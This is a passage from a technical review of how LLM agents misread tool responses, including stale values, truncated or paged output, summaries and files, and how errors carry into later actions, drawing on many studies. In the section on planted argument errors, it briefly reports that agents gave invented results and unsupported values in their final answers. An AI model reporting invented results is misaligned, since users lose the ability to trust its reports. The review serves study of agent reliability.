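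When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category in 56% of cases, gave no value in 42%, and invented one in 0.2%. The gap between scores for first and latest values varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170.

The studies disagree on two points. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist old values better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and resistance. They suggest this is because their sample had more models that use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes total size a poor measure. They also found that, with few updates, wrong answers came mostly from the start of the sequence, whereas in the other two studies they came from just before the end. An agent that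 gets a price wrong could therefore report either the original price or the one just before the current price.

### Why an old value can win

A model might give an old value because it has lost the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this with 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) to identify the current value from the model's internal state just before it answers.

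When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 82%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%. So the probes could still recover the current value from the models' internal states, although this doesn't show whether the models use it.

The researchers then compared how much attention went to the old values and to the current one. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence for this part of the diagnosis is therefore much stronger in Qwen.

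To test cause and effect in Qwen, the researchers paired each failed prompt with a nearly identical one that the model got right, then copied parts of the internal state from the successful run into the failed one. That state includes each token's key, a set of numbers that affects the token's attention score. Replacing the keys of the old values closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current answer. Replacing the key of the current value made the error worse.

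The softmax formula explains how old values can win together even if each is weaker than the current one. Suppose the current value scores Δ higher than each of k old values. Its share of the attention that goes to these values is

share = 1 / (1 + k · e^(−Δ))

If the current value's score leads each old value's by 2, it gets about 88% of the weight against one old value, 42% against ten and 7% against a hundred, even though its own score hasn't changed. To keep 88% against ten old values, its lead would have to grow to about 4.3.

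The current value still has by far the largest share, at 42%, since each of the ten old values gets only about 6%. A model that always chose the value with the largest share would still be right. Guo and colleagues instead make the simplifying assumption that the model copies each value with a probability equal to its share. But they found a similar shift in Pythia-160M, a very small model. One of the attention heads that mattered most gave the current value 75% of its attention when the model answered correctly and 40% when it answered with an old value.

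A later value doesn't always get a higher score either. Many models encode position with rotary encoding, which makes the score rise and fall in waves with distance. In a made-up case with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, a current value one token back is favored over an old value five tokens back by about 6 to 1. If both are five tokens further back, the odds reverse, even though their order is the same. Real models combine many such waves and can learn to take order into account.

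Repeating an old value can make a model more likely to give an outdated answer. In one comparison, a user mentioned an earlier choice and said that it no longer applied. Qwen gave that value or another old one 37% of the time when the remark came 2 to 8 messages before the question, and 15% when it came 20 to 32 messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value. An agent could cause the same problem by telling the employee that the refund will be 64.00 and then looking up the order again, though the study didn't test this.

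### Redirecting attention

If too much attention on old values causes the error, shifting attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues shifted it without retraining the models. A program first identified the current and old values in the dialogue. Just before the model began its answer, they raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered the scores of the old values in selected attention heads.

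The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the seven models. The last column gives results for a simpler alternative, in which the program's result appears as a reminder before the question.

| Model | No help | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
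| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The first four models used a version that adjusts the change to each prompt. Qwen2.5-14B used a fixed change, which had almost no effect. In all seven models, at least 98% of initially correct answers stayed correct.

The method is stronger as evidence about the cause than as a remedy. It needs access to the model's internal computations, which developers don't have when they use a commercial model through an API. It also needs a program that can identify the current value, and such a program could answer the question itself. In the tests, the program recognised updates by the dialogues' fixed wording, and the researchers asked only direct questions about one value. A reminder also requires identifying the current value, but it works with any model.

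### Simple updates and long histories

The leading reasoning models rarely make the simple form of this error. When an item had 256 old identifiers before its current one, GPT-4o gave the current one in at most 4 of 36 cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34.

Models also did well when they had to act on the updated values. In 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios, the requirements changed several times, and the model had to choose the best booking or timetable. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. In the other attempts, the model refused, was cut off or answered in an unusable form, and it never gave a readable decision based on old requirements.

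Long histories of changes that depend on earlier ones are much harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which 16 slots hold parcels or software builds, and each operation rotates the contents of two, three or four slots. The model has to ignore operations that are cancelled or only apply to a test environment. After 2,048 operations, it must say what is in one slot. The prompt contains the full log and the rules, but the model can't run code.

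GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached its output limit of 128,000 tokens before it finished answering. Both models got all 40 right when they received a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

Guo and colleagues offer only weak evidence that these failures are a frontier-model version of the same problem. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. But with only 16 items and thousands of moves, nearly every item has probably been in every slot at some point, so almost any wrong answer would fit that description.

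A slip in a long calculation is at least as likely an explanation as the use of an out-of-date value. In one failure, Opus correctly traced a slot's contents backwards through 210 moves, then made a mistake with about a quarter of the log left. A full trace would therefore take about 280 moves. A model that gets 99.8% of moves right would complete a trace of that length correctly 57% of the time, and Opus was right in 58% of the answers it finished. This resembles the accumulation of small errors in counting more than a choice between an old price and a new one.

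The result still matters for agents because some tools return a history instead of the current state. An agent might have to work out what a customer owes from a list of charges, discounts, reversals and partial refunds. In a pilot with four logs, Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro got every answer right when the log included an accurate summary of the state before the last 512 operations.

### Updates that are hard to recognise

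In these tests, the new value clearly replaced the old one. A real response may make an earlier value out of date without mentioning that value. For example, if the order list shows an order as open and a later courier response shows that the customer has received it, the open status is probably wrong.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. If the user then asks for a commuting plan, the model should not recommend cycling. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best one handled 55.2% of the queries correctly. Models often had the newer information but didn't act on it, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old situation still held. The test used personal conversations, so the figure may not apply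 to business records.

Agents that store facts for later use may also retrieve the wrong version of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested a memory containing several versions of facts such as which team an athlete plays for. Ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of queries, because the old and new sentences matched the question about equally well.

Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version usually stayed in the results, where it could still mislead a model that read them. Two ways of managing the memory returned the same first result for every query but differed in how many old versions came after it. When the results showed no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 30 points between the two methods, and the other's by 66. Putting the newest record first may not be enough if old ones remain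 below it.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In the hardest tasks, the memory system supplied the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### When the outside system changes

A tool response shows the state of a system at the moment of the call. Suppose an agent finds a flight with an available seat at 89.00 and asks the customer to confirm, and the customer replies 20 minutes later. By then, someone else may have taken the seat, or the fare may have gone up to 119.00, but the agent's context still shows an available seat at 89.00.

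If the seat is gone, the airline's system will normally reject the booking, and the agent will find out. But if only the fare has changed, the booking may go through at a price the customer never accepted. The agent may also get no error message when it uses an old value to calculate something, such as a refund or an insurance payment.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) created such changes in two simulated office systems. In the first, an agent had to book a suitable clinic appointment using information from emails, a calendar and a booking site. The agent saw a session's location, which then changed as the agent started to fill in the booking form. The original page showed the new location, so the agent could have checked it at any time.

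Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page gave no extra information. With a reminder to check and a link to the session's page, it succeeded in two. It followed the link in only one of the 16. When the confirmation page also showed the new location, it succeeded in 15.

In the second system, the agent had to approve insurance claims. The right amount was the claim minus the deductible, up to the current policy's limit. That limit changed after the agent had read it. The table shows how many of ten claims each model handled correctly.

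| Model | Nothing extra shown | Current policy shown before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 5 |

Opus reopened the policy in all ten cases without being prompted, although it had almost never checked the clinic's location. The wording may explain the difference, since the insurance task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic task had no such phrase. Whether an agent looks again therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

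The samples are small, with one attempt per case. The clinic result remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the study, but Sonnet's improvement does not, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Every main test contained a change, so the success rates don't measure how often agents would use outdated values in ordinary work.

### Telling the agent that something changed

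*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) studies the same problem with files. In its opening example, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

For a larger test, they took 40 questions that require facts from several documents. They altered a fact in the files, let the agent read it, then immediately restored the original text. The agent had to give the answer that matched the restored files. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly with different kinds of help.

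| Help | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must view the change before it answers | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software updates or removes the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed, so the questions themselves weren't too hard. The scores without help may even be inflated, because the questions concern real facts and a model could sometimes have answered correctly from its training without rereading the file.

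The third row links the two kinds of outdated value. The agents had seen both the old and the new text by the time they answered, yet GLM 5.2 still got nine questions wrong and Sonnet four, most likely by using the old text. With Sonnet, this method used about twice as many tokens as the software that corrected the context.

That software, called Concord, records which file each piece of text came from and monitors the file for changes. It updates the text in the context directly after small changes, but after larger ones it removes the old text and instructs the agent to reread the file. Its perfect score depends on detecting every change, which was easy in this test because all edits went through one tool that Concord monitored. An airline's booking system may not send notifications when fares change, in which case the software would have to keep checking the current fare.

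### Whether agents know when to fetch again

Without a notification, an agent has to judge whether its data is likely to have changed. A share price can be out of date within seconds, while a published regulation may stay the same for years. Calling every tool again before every answer would avoid most outdated values, but it would be slower and cost more money.

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared agents' decisions about whether to repeat a tool call with people's. They wrote conversations for 76 situations, ranging from stock trading to archive searches, and varied how much time passed before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

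Each of 18 models received a score that averaged two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted a new call, and how often it answered directly when they didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the conversation showed how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

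Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when people thought a new call was unnecessary. Models also made more calls in conversations with more messages, which suggests that they partly used the number of messages to estimate elapsed time. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp.

A general reminder that the environment may change had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples clearly helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but not most others. Training on examples of the human judgements greatly improved the small open-weight models the researchers tried it on. The test measured agreement with people and never checked whether a value had actually changed, so a model could score well and still be wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggest that newer models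 still differ widely in when they recheck a value.

Fetching a value again also adds another version of it to the context. Unless the harness removes old versions, an agent that checks a fare ten times has nine earlier fares to ignore. This is probably a small risk for the strongest models with a plain list of prices, given their results with 256 old identifiers, but weaker models could lose some of the benefit of checking.

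Even after a new lookup, a value can change before the agent acts on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) argues that fresh data at the moment of decision isn't enough, because the decision has to be right when it is carried out. It recommends recording what each decision depends on, passing on relevant updates until the decision can no longer change, and checking when each change takes effect. For the flight, this would mean linking the planned booking to the fare of 89.00 and reopening the decision if the fare changes before payment. The agent could still miss a last-second change unless the booking system rejects requests based on an outdated fare.

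## Responses that are cut short, paged or saved to a file

The tool or the harness can keep part of a long response out of the agent's context by cutting the response short, returning only one page of it, summarising it or saving it to a file. The table shows what an agent might see of the shop's 143 orders in each case, and the mistake that could follow.

| Method | What the model sees | Likely false conclusion |
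|---|---|---|
| Cut at a limit | The first 20 orders, half of the next one and perhaps a note about the cut | An order missing from the text doesn't exist |
| Return one page | 50 complete orders, perhaps with the total | The shop has 31 open orders |
| Summarise | A sentence such as "31 orders are open" | The figure covers all orders |
| Save to a file | The file's location, perhaps with a preview or an index | The preview, or some other file, holds everything the task needs |

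### Cutting at a limit

A harness can keep only the first few thousand characters of each response. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this truncation in an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux kernel logs. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 responses, and every cut left invalid JSON. Even the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window.

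Tools usually write their fields in the same order, so cutting responses short keeps removing the same ones. In this case the responses held two lists of containers, which are programs that run isolated from one another. One list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and the other in 4.7%. With a log from a production system, the 6,000-character limit let through 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 in the later one.

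In the order example, the numbers 50 and 143 come first, so a response cut off after 20 records would still include them. The agent could then notice that 30 orders were missing from the page. If the tool wrote these numbers at the end, the cut would remove them too.

The cut does less harm to the final answer when the agent can get the same fact another way. In the 720 runs, the agent found 40 to 55 of every 60 faults when the evidence was in the surviving list, but at most 24 of 60 when it was in the other list. The two kinds of fault may also differ in difficulty, so Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then reintroduced only the cut. The agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but with the cut it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53.

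The culprit in that experiment was the busiest process in the log, so it came near the top of every table the agent computed. In the production log, where the culprit didn't stand out, the agent failed in all five runs when responses were cut short and succeeded in three of six when they weren't, although with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. An agent counting open orders is worse off, because it has no other way to find the total unless the tool reports one.

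Some harnesses tell the model about the cut. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) shows a response that breaks off in the middle of a record and ends with a truncation notice in capitals. The call technically succeeded, and the paper classifies it that way. Sehgal and colleagues found that two of seven agent frameworks cut general tool output without regard to its structure. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. A third framework has a component that cuts only between whole lines and tells the model it has done so.

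Even when few responses are cut short, many runs can be affected. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in only 518 of 56,164 tool responses from a coding agent, but these were spread over 367 of 600 runs. Many logs don't show how much is missing, because they record what the model received rather than what the tool produced. *Harness or Model?* (2026) lowered one harness's limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 but couldn't establish whether the lower limit had taken effect, because the logs had kept only a 2,000-character preview of each response.

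### Limits in current products

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code mostly saves long responses instead of cutting them. According to Anthropic's documentation, a successful text response from an MCP tool goes to a file by default if it exceeds 25,000 tokens or 50,000 characters. The model then gets a message with the file's location. A tool's developer can raise its character limit to as much as 500,000. Claude Code does cut error messages longer than about 11,000 characters. It keeps the first and last 5,000 and inserts a marker that gives the number of characters removed.

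OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex includes an optional setting for how many tokens to keep from each tool response. The sample value is 12,000. Without the setting, Codex uses the model's default.

Each order in the example takes up about 125 characters, so about 400 orders fit within Claude Code's 50,000-character limit. If the tool returned all 143 orders, the harness would show them all to the model. The longer responses that Kate and colleagues collected would go to a file.

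### Pages that look complete

A page of results contains whole records in valid JSON, so it doesn't look broken. An agent that has read just the first page of the order list can conclude only that the shop has between 31 and 124 open orders. It can't safely scale up the 31 in proportion to the total either. If the tool lists the newest orders first, the other 93 are older and more of them have probably shipped.

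An agent needs some sign that more records exist, or it may mistake one page for the full result. Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Of the tools that limit their results in MCP servers and agent toolkits, about two in five gave no count, flag or notice. Most of these get their data from an API that does provide one. For example, Stripe's payment API returns a field that shows whether more customers exist, but a tool built on it drops that field. The June 2025 version of MCP has no standard field for marking a tool response as partial.

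A warning that there may be other matches works much better in the response itself than in the tool's description, even though the description is in the prompt from the start. The newest models Zhao and colleagues tested rarely cancelled a reservation when the response pointed to a second match, but they did so in 38% to 81% of runs when only the description said that the tool returns the first match.

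Even an agent that knows about further pages may not fetch them. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. Oversized responses were common, with 37% of calls to one tool returning more than 8,000 tokens, yet the logs contained no request for a second part of any response. Petrova and colleagues haven't confirmed this outside their own software, and they counted only explicit requests for the next part, not narrower searches an agent may have run instead.

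Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in their newest models, which opened the second record in every run where the response's count included it. Those models are newer than most in use when the logs were made. They also had to open only one more record before taking an irreversible action, which gave them more reason to continue than an agent that has to fetch ten more pages for a routine count.

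For a lookup, the first page may be enough. Petrova and colleagues asked five models to pick the file that needed fixing from a list of candidates that always included the right one. Ranking the right file first in about 70% of lists instead of 50% changed accuracy by less than three points. The researchers told the models to ignore the order, which may have weakened any effect. Still, the models generally found the file wherever it was on the page. For a count, though, any missing page can change the result.

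### Data lost before it reaches the harness

Many agent tools are wrappers, thin layers of software that call a provider's API, which in turn gives access to a database. Each layer can leave out information. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such omissions in 15 biomedical resources available through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific tools. They define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, with nothing that adequately informs the agent or user of the gap.

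An AI agent first compared the websites, APIs and wrappers of these resources and proposed possible failures. The researchers turned the proposals into test questions, which an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite answered through ToolUniverse. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures, 52 of which arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 cases), followed by differences in searching, filtering or ranking (20). The agent misinterpreted what it received in only five cases.

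The search tool for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, for example, returns at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries, so an agent that counts the results of a broad search could report exactly 1,000. The interface to Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returns values without their unit. When a trial has posted no results, the ClinicalTrials.gov website shows this, but the wrapper reports success and returns an empty list, which an agent could take to mean that the trial found nothing.

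The agent mistook one page of results from the European Union's clinical trials register for the full set. More generally, Singh and colleagues observed that the agent usually disclosed obvious errors, such as an unavailable API, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

The researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem, and they chose the 15 resources partly for that reason, so the audit's 46% failure rate (91 of 198 cases) doesn't apply to tool calls in general. The audit is better evidence of where data goes missing. Most of the losses it found occurred before the model read anything, so a model that reads more accurately would not prevent them.

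### Summaries

When the context gets too long, the harness can replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for the number of tokens at which Codex does this automatically. The sample configuration sets this optional value to 64,000.

A summary can turn a correct reading into a false statement by dropping a few words. If the agent noted that 31 of the 50 orders shown were open, and the summary keeps only "31 orders are open", the count now appears to cover every order. The model can't check the count against the list, because the list is no longer in its context.

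A summary can also omit work the agent has done. In an example from *CocoaBench* (2026), an agent was comparing drug trial results from 47 papers when the harness silently removed the agent's early findings to make room. The agent noted that the results were missing, fetched the same data again and restarted parts of the task, until the run stopped at turn 71 with an incomplete answer. This was a single run, but it shows why *TurnCost* recommends that a harness mark removed content and give the agent a way to retrieve it.

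### A simulator report saved to a file

A file preserves the whole response, but the agent has to open it and find the right part. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects accuracy and at which step agents go wrong. They used PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, and 158 multiple-choice questions about quantities such as pH. For each question, the agent writes an input file, runs the simulation and looks up the answer. The wrong options for numerical questions typically differ from the right one in the last digit, so estimating isn't enough. The researchers had re-run an original set of 200 questions and removed 42 with wrong answer keys, missing units or other defects.

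Each simulation writes a report, which can be up to 847,000 characters long. The agent can also request a second file containing only the quantities it chooses, which shows the same values with more digits. The researchers delivered the report in six ways:

- Inline: the tool response contains the report, without its middle if it is longer than 100,000 characters.
- Index: the response lists the report's sections and their line numbers, and the agent opens the lines it wants.
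- Search: the response contains no part of the report, and the agent searches the file for words or patterns.
- Hybrid: the agent gets the report inline if it fits within 100,000 characters and the index otherwise.
- Index with a source instruction: the prompt says to take the answer from the report and not from the agent's own file.
- Index with a rounding instruction: the prompt says to round correctly and not to cut off digits, but names no file.

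PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input. The researchers could therefore re-run all 11,007 simulator calls the agents had made and see exactly what each one produced. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they asked three questions about each run, without needing a person or another model to judge:

1. Computed: did any of the agent's simulations print the right value?
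2. Seen: if so, did that value appear in the text the agent received?
3. Used: if so, did the agent choose the right answer?

If p, s and c are the shares of runs that pass each stage, then

accuracy = p · s · c + u

where u is the share of runs that gave the right answer without having seen the right value, for example by picking the nearest option. The table compares inline delivery with the index. Complete logs of inline runs weren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

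| Model | Delivery | Report unopened | Computed | Seen | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 0% | 53% | 99% | 94% |
| | Index | 53% | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 0% | 65% | 97% | 95% |
| | Index | 60% | 63% | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 0% | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| | Index | 42% | 80% | 91% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Index | 11% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

With the index, the three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and typically answered from their own second file. Sonnet also read its own file in 63% of runs, about as often as GPT-5.4, but it rarely left the report unopened. The GPT models computed the right value at least about as often as before. They lost accuracy because they saw that value less often and used it less often when they did see it.

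Over all runs, the index lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 result was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models, and the agents had also run different simulations in the two conditions. To change only the delivery, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2's inline runs right after their first successful simulation and continued each one both with the report inline and with the index. Across 131 questions and three repeats, the model answered 280 of 393 correctly with the report inline and 243 with the index, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

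GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no detectable change in overall accuracy with the index. With it, GPT-5.4 saw and used the right value less often but ran the right simulation more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### The case of 2.75065

One question asks for the pH of water after a little sulfuric acid is added. The options are 2.745, 2.748, 2.750 and 2.751. The simulator's report gives the right answer, 2.751. GPT-5.1 received an index that pointed to the relevant section, but it opened its own file instead and found 2.75065. This rounds to 2.751, but the model dropped the last two digits and chose 2.750.

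Cutting off digits instead of rounding was a common error. In some runs, rounding the value the model saw gave the right option, while cutting off digits gave a wrong one. With the index, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Sonnet in one of 35.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model how to round. The table shows that this didn't help, whereas naming the right file did.

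| Instruction with the index | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: right value used | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: right value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 89% | 57% | 84% |
| Round correctly | 46% | 82% | 55% | 82% |
| Answer from the report | 2% | 99% | 0% | 99% |

With the rounding instruction, the agents still read the longer numbers, and they still cut off digits in about seven of ten cases where it mattered. The report already gives each value with as many digits as the options, so an agent that reads it only has to find the matching option. Naming the report therefore removed the rounding step.

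With this instruction, GPT-5.2 returned to its inline accuracy. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but stayed about five below its inline score. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, about eight points above its inline score, because it still ran better simulations. The hybrid method had much the same effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 without any instruction, since the report was usually in their context.

Rounding explains only part of the loss. If every answer with cut-off digits had counted as correct, GPT-5.1 would still have lost 8.5 points. Sometimes its own file contained a different quantity, such as a logarithm, and the model answered from that.

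The harm also depends on the form of the answer. In a version of the test without options, GPT-5.4 had to write the number itself. It did not open the report on 97 of 145 questions and usually gave more digits than the report does. This made little difference to its accuracy, because the test accepted the longer number. An agent's preference for its own file is therefore risky mainly when the two files differ in a way that matters to the next step, for example when a tool accepts only values from a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues did not set a reasoning effort for the GPT models, and more reasoning or newer models might give different results.

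### When a file is worth the risk

The main arguments for saving responses to files are that it can use fewer tokens and take up less of the context window. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. The text passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. A longer document might not fit in the context window at all, and the model may make mistakes when it copies a large document. A file avoids these problems if software can transfer the data directly.

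The savings are smaller when the agent has to read the data anyway. In the simulator study, the index reduced input tokens by only 6% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, partly because opening a file takes extra steps, which also use tokens. For GPT-5.2, the hybrid method used slightly fewer tokens than the index and was more accurate.

The extra steps can also leave an agent without an answer. Gemini 3 Flash ran out of its 24 steps on 80 of the 158 questions with the index and on 33 with the report inline. The main analysis excluded it because it so often gave no usable answer, but its usable answers were right over 90% of the time in both conditions.

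Zhang and colleagues' review reports mixed results from other research. Sen and colleagues (2026) found that saving search results to files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of harness and model. McMillan (2026) found that putting a database's schema in files slightly helped leading models but hurt open-weight ones. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that files help when the material is far larger than the context window.

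The evidence mostly favours putting a response in the context when it fits comfortably. In the GPT-5.2 replay, 115 reports were short enough to show in full. For these, 75% of answers were right with the report inline and 65% with the index. Counting is probably an exception, because models count long lists poorly even when they can see every record.

Saving a long response to a file keeps the part that would otherwise be cut, but this helps only if the agent opens the file at the right place. The simulator study doesn't show that saving the full report leads to better answers. On the 16 longest reports, GPT-5.2 was right 42% of the time when the harness cut out the middle and 38% with the index, a difference of two answers out of 48.

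## From a misreading to a wrong action

Suppose the agent in the order-list example confuses the two M. Lopez records and takes 48213970, the Cardiff order, for the one in Leeds. The mistake can pass through the rest of the task without a single error message:

1. The agent looks up order 48213970 before cancelling it. The tool returns an open order for a desk lamp from M. Lopez, priced at 89.00. Only the city is wrong, and the agent overlooks it.
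2. The agent cancels the order. The number is valid, so the tool reports success.
3. The agent tells the employee that it has cancelled the Leeds order and that the refund is 89.00.
4. The employee asks it to notify the customer. The agent takes the email address from order 48213970 and writes to the customer in Cardiff.

In the last two steps, the agent reads the text accurately, but the text is about the wrong order. The success message is also true, since the tool did cancel 48213970. But the tool never received the word "Leeds", so its message can't show that this was the order the employee meant. Several passages in the context now agree on the number, and all of them stem from the same mistake. If the agent treats them as confirmation, it will see less reason to recheck than it did at the start.

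An agent's own check can mislead it in the same way. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of bookkeeping tasks, describes a run in which the model Muse Spark 1.1 reviewed how a law firm had recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. The firm's ledger and its accounting system both showed a balance of zero, so the model concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. But it had missed $23,500 of attorney fees that the firm had booked to a different account, and the two balances matched because both left those fees out.

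In a real trace published in *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent in tau-bench's simulated shop fetched a product's details and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A program that recounted the options confirmed that the tool response listed a different number. The published trace shows no later call that used the wrong count, so it is evidence of a wrong statement but not of a wrong action.

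### What one wrong argument does to the rest of a task

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the later steps by planting errors. Seven models did weather, calendar and medical tasks with simulated tools, once normally and once with an error. In the second run, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London, another patient's ID or a date 180 days off. The agent then continued with the result of the altered call.

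Because the tools are simulated, a program could work out what each correct call would have returned. It then checked the agent's calls, any changes the agent made and the values in its answer. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the planted error raised the failure rate by 22 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5), from 52.4% to 74.5%.

That average includes many runs in which the altered call never took effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, made no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error. In the 376 pairs where the agent called at least one tool and no call failed validation, the failure rate rose from 26.3% without the error to 71.0% with it. The agent failed 186, or about two-thirds, of the 277 tasks in this group that it had solved without the error. Gurram selected this group by what happened in the altered runs, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the overall result.

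Agents rarely corrected the error. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In 135 of those, the final answer also contained values that the correct tool response didn't support. Most of the other failures were unfinished tasks, refusals or invented results. A simple monitor that watched for error messages didn't help, because the altered call ran normally. The monitor fired about as often on runs with a planted error as on the same tasks without one.

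The size of the effect depends heavily on the scoring method. Gurram scored the same pairs in two other ways, by a vote of three language models and by matching words against a reference text. The table shows the change in failure rate in percentage points.

| Scoring method | All pairs | Calls ran without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks calls and values | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Vote of three language models | +2.5 | +9.6 |
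| Word matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The references described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the correct answer, so a fluent report on the wrong city could pass. A company that reviews its agent's answers without the underlying tool responses would probably miss many misreadings for the same reason.

A planted error differs somewhat from a misreading. These agents had usually asked for the right city themselves, so a result for another city should have looked odd. An agent that has misread a record lacks that clue because it believes it has the right one, so it may recover even less often. On the other hand, most of the models are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the harness didn't show them which arguments each tool expected. Newer models may recover more often. An earlier version of the paper gave a propagation probability of about 0.62, but Gurram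 has withdrawn that figure because the method didn't measure propagation.

### How often misreading makes a run fail

Three studies from 2026 sorted failures by cause, and their figures for misread tool output range from nothing to a third.

| Study | Failures | Who assigned the labels | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs | Three people | Misinterpretation of tool output | 31% |
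| Benchek and colleagues | 74 low-scoring runs | A language model | Tool use failure, which includes misread output | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | 397 from research papers | A person, with a language model as second reviewer | Perception interpretation failure | 8.6% |
| | 1,196 from GitHub | Same | Same | 1.0% |

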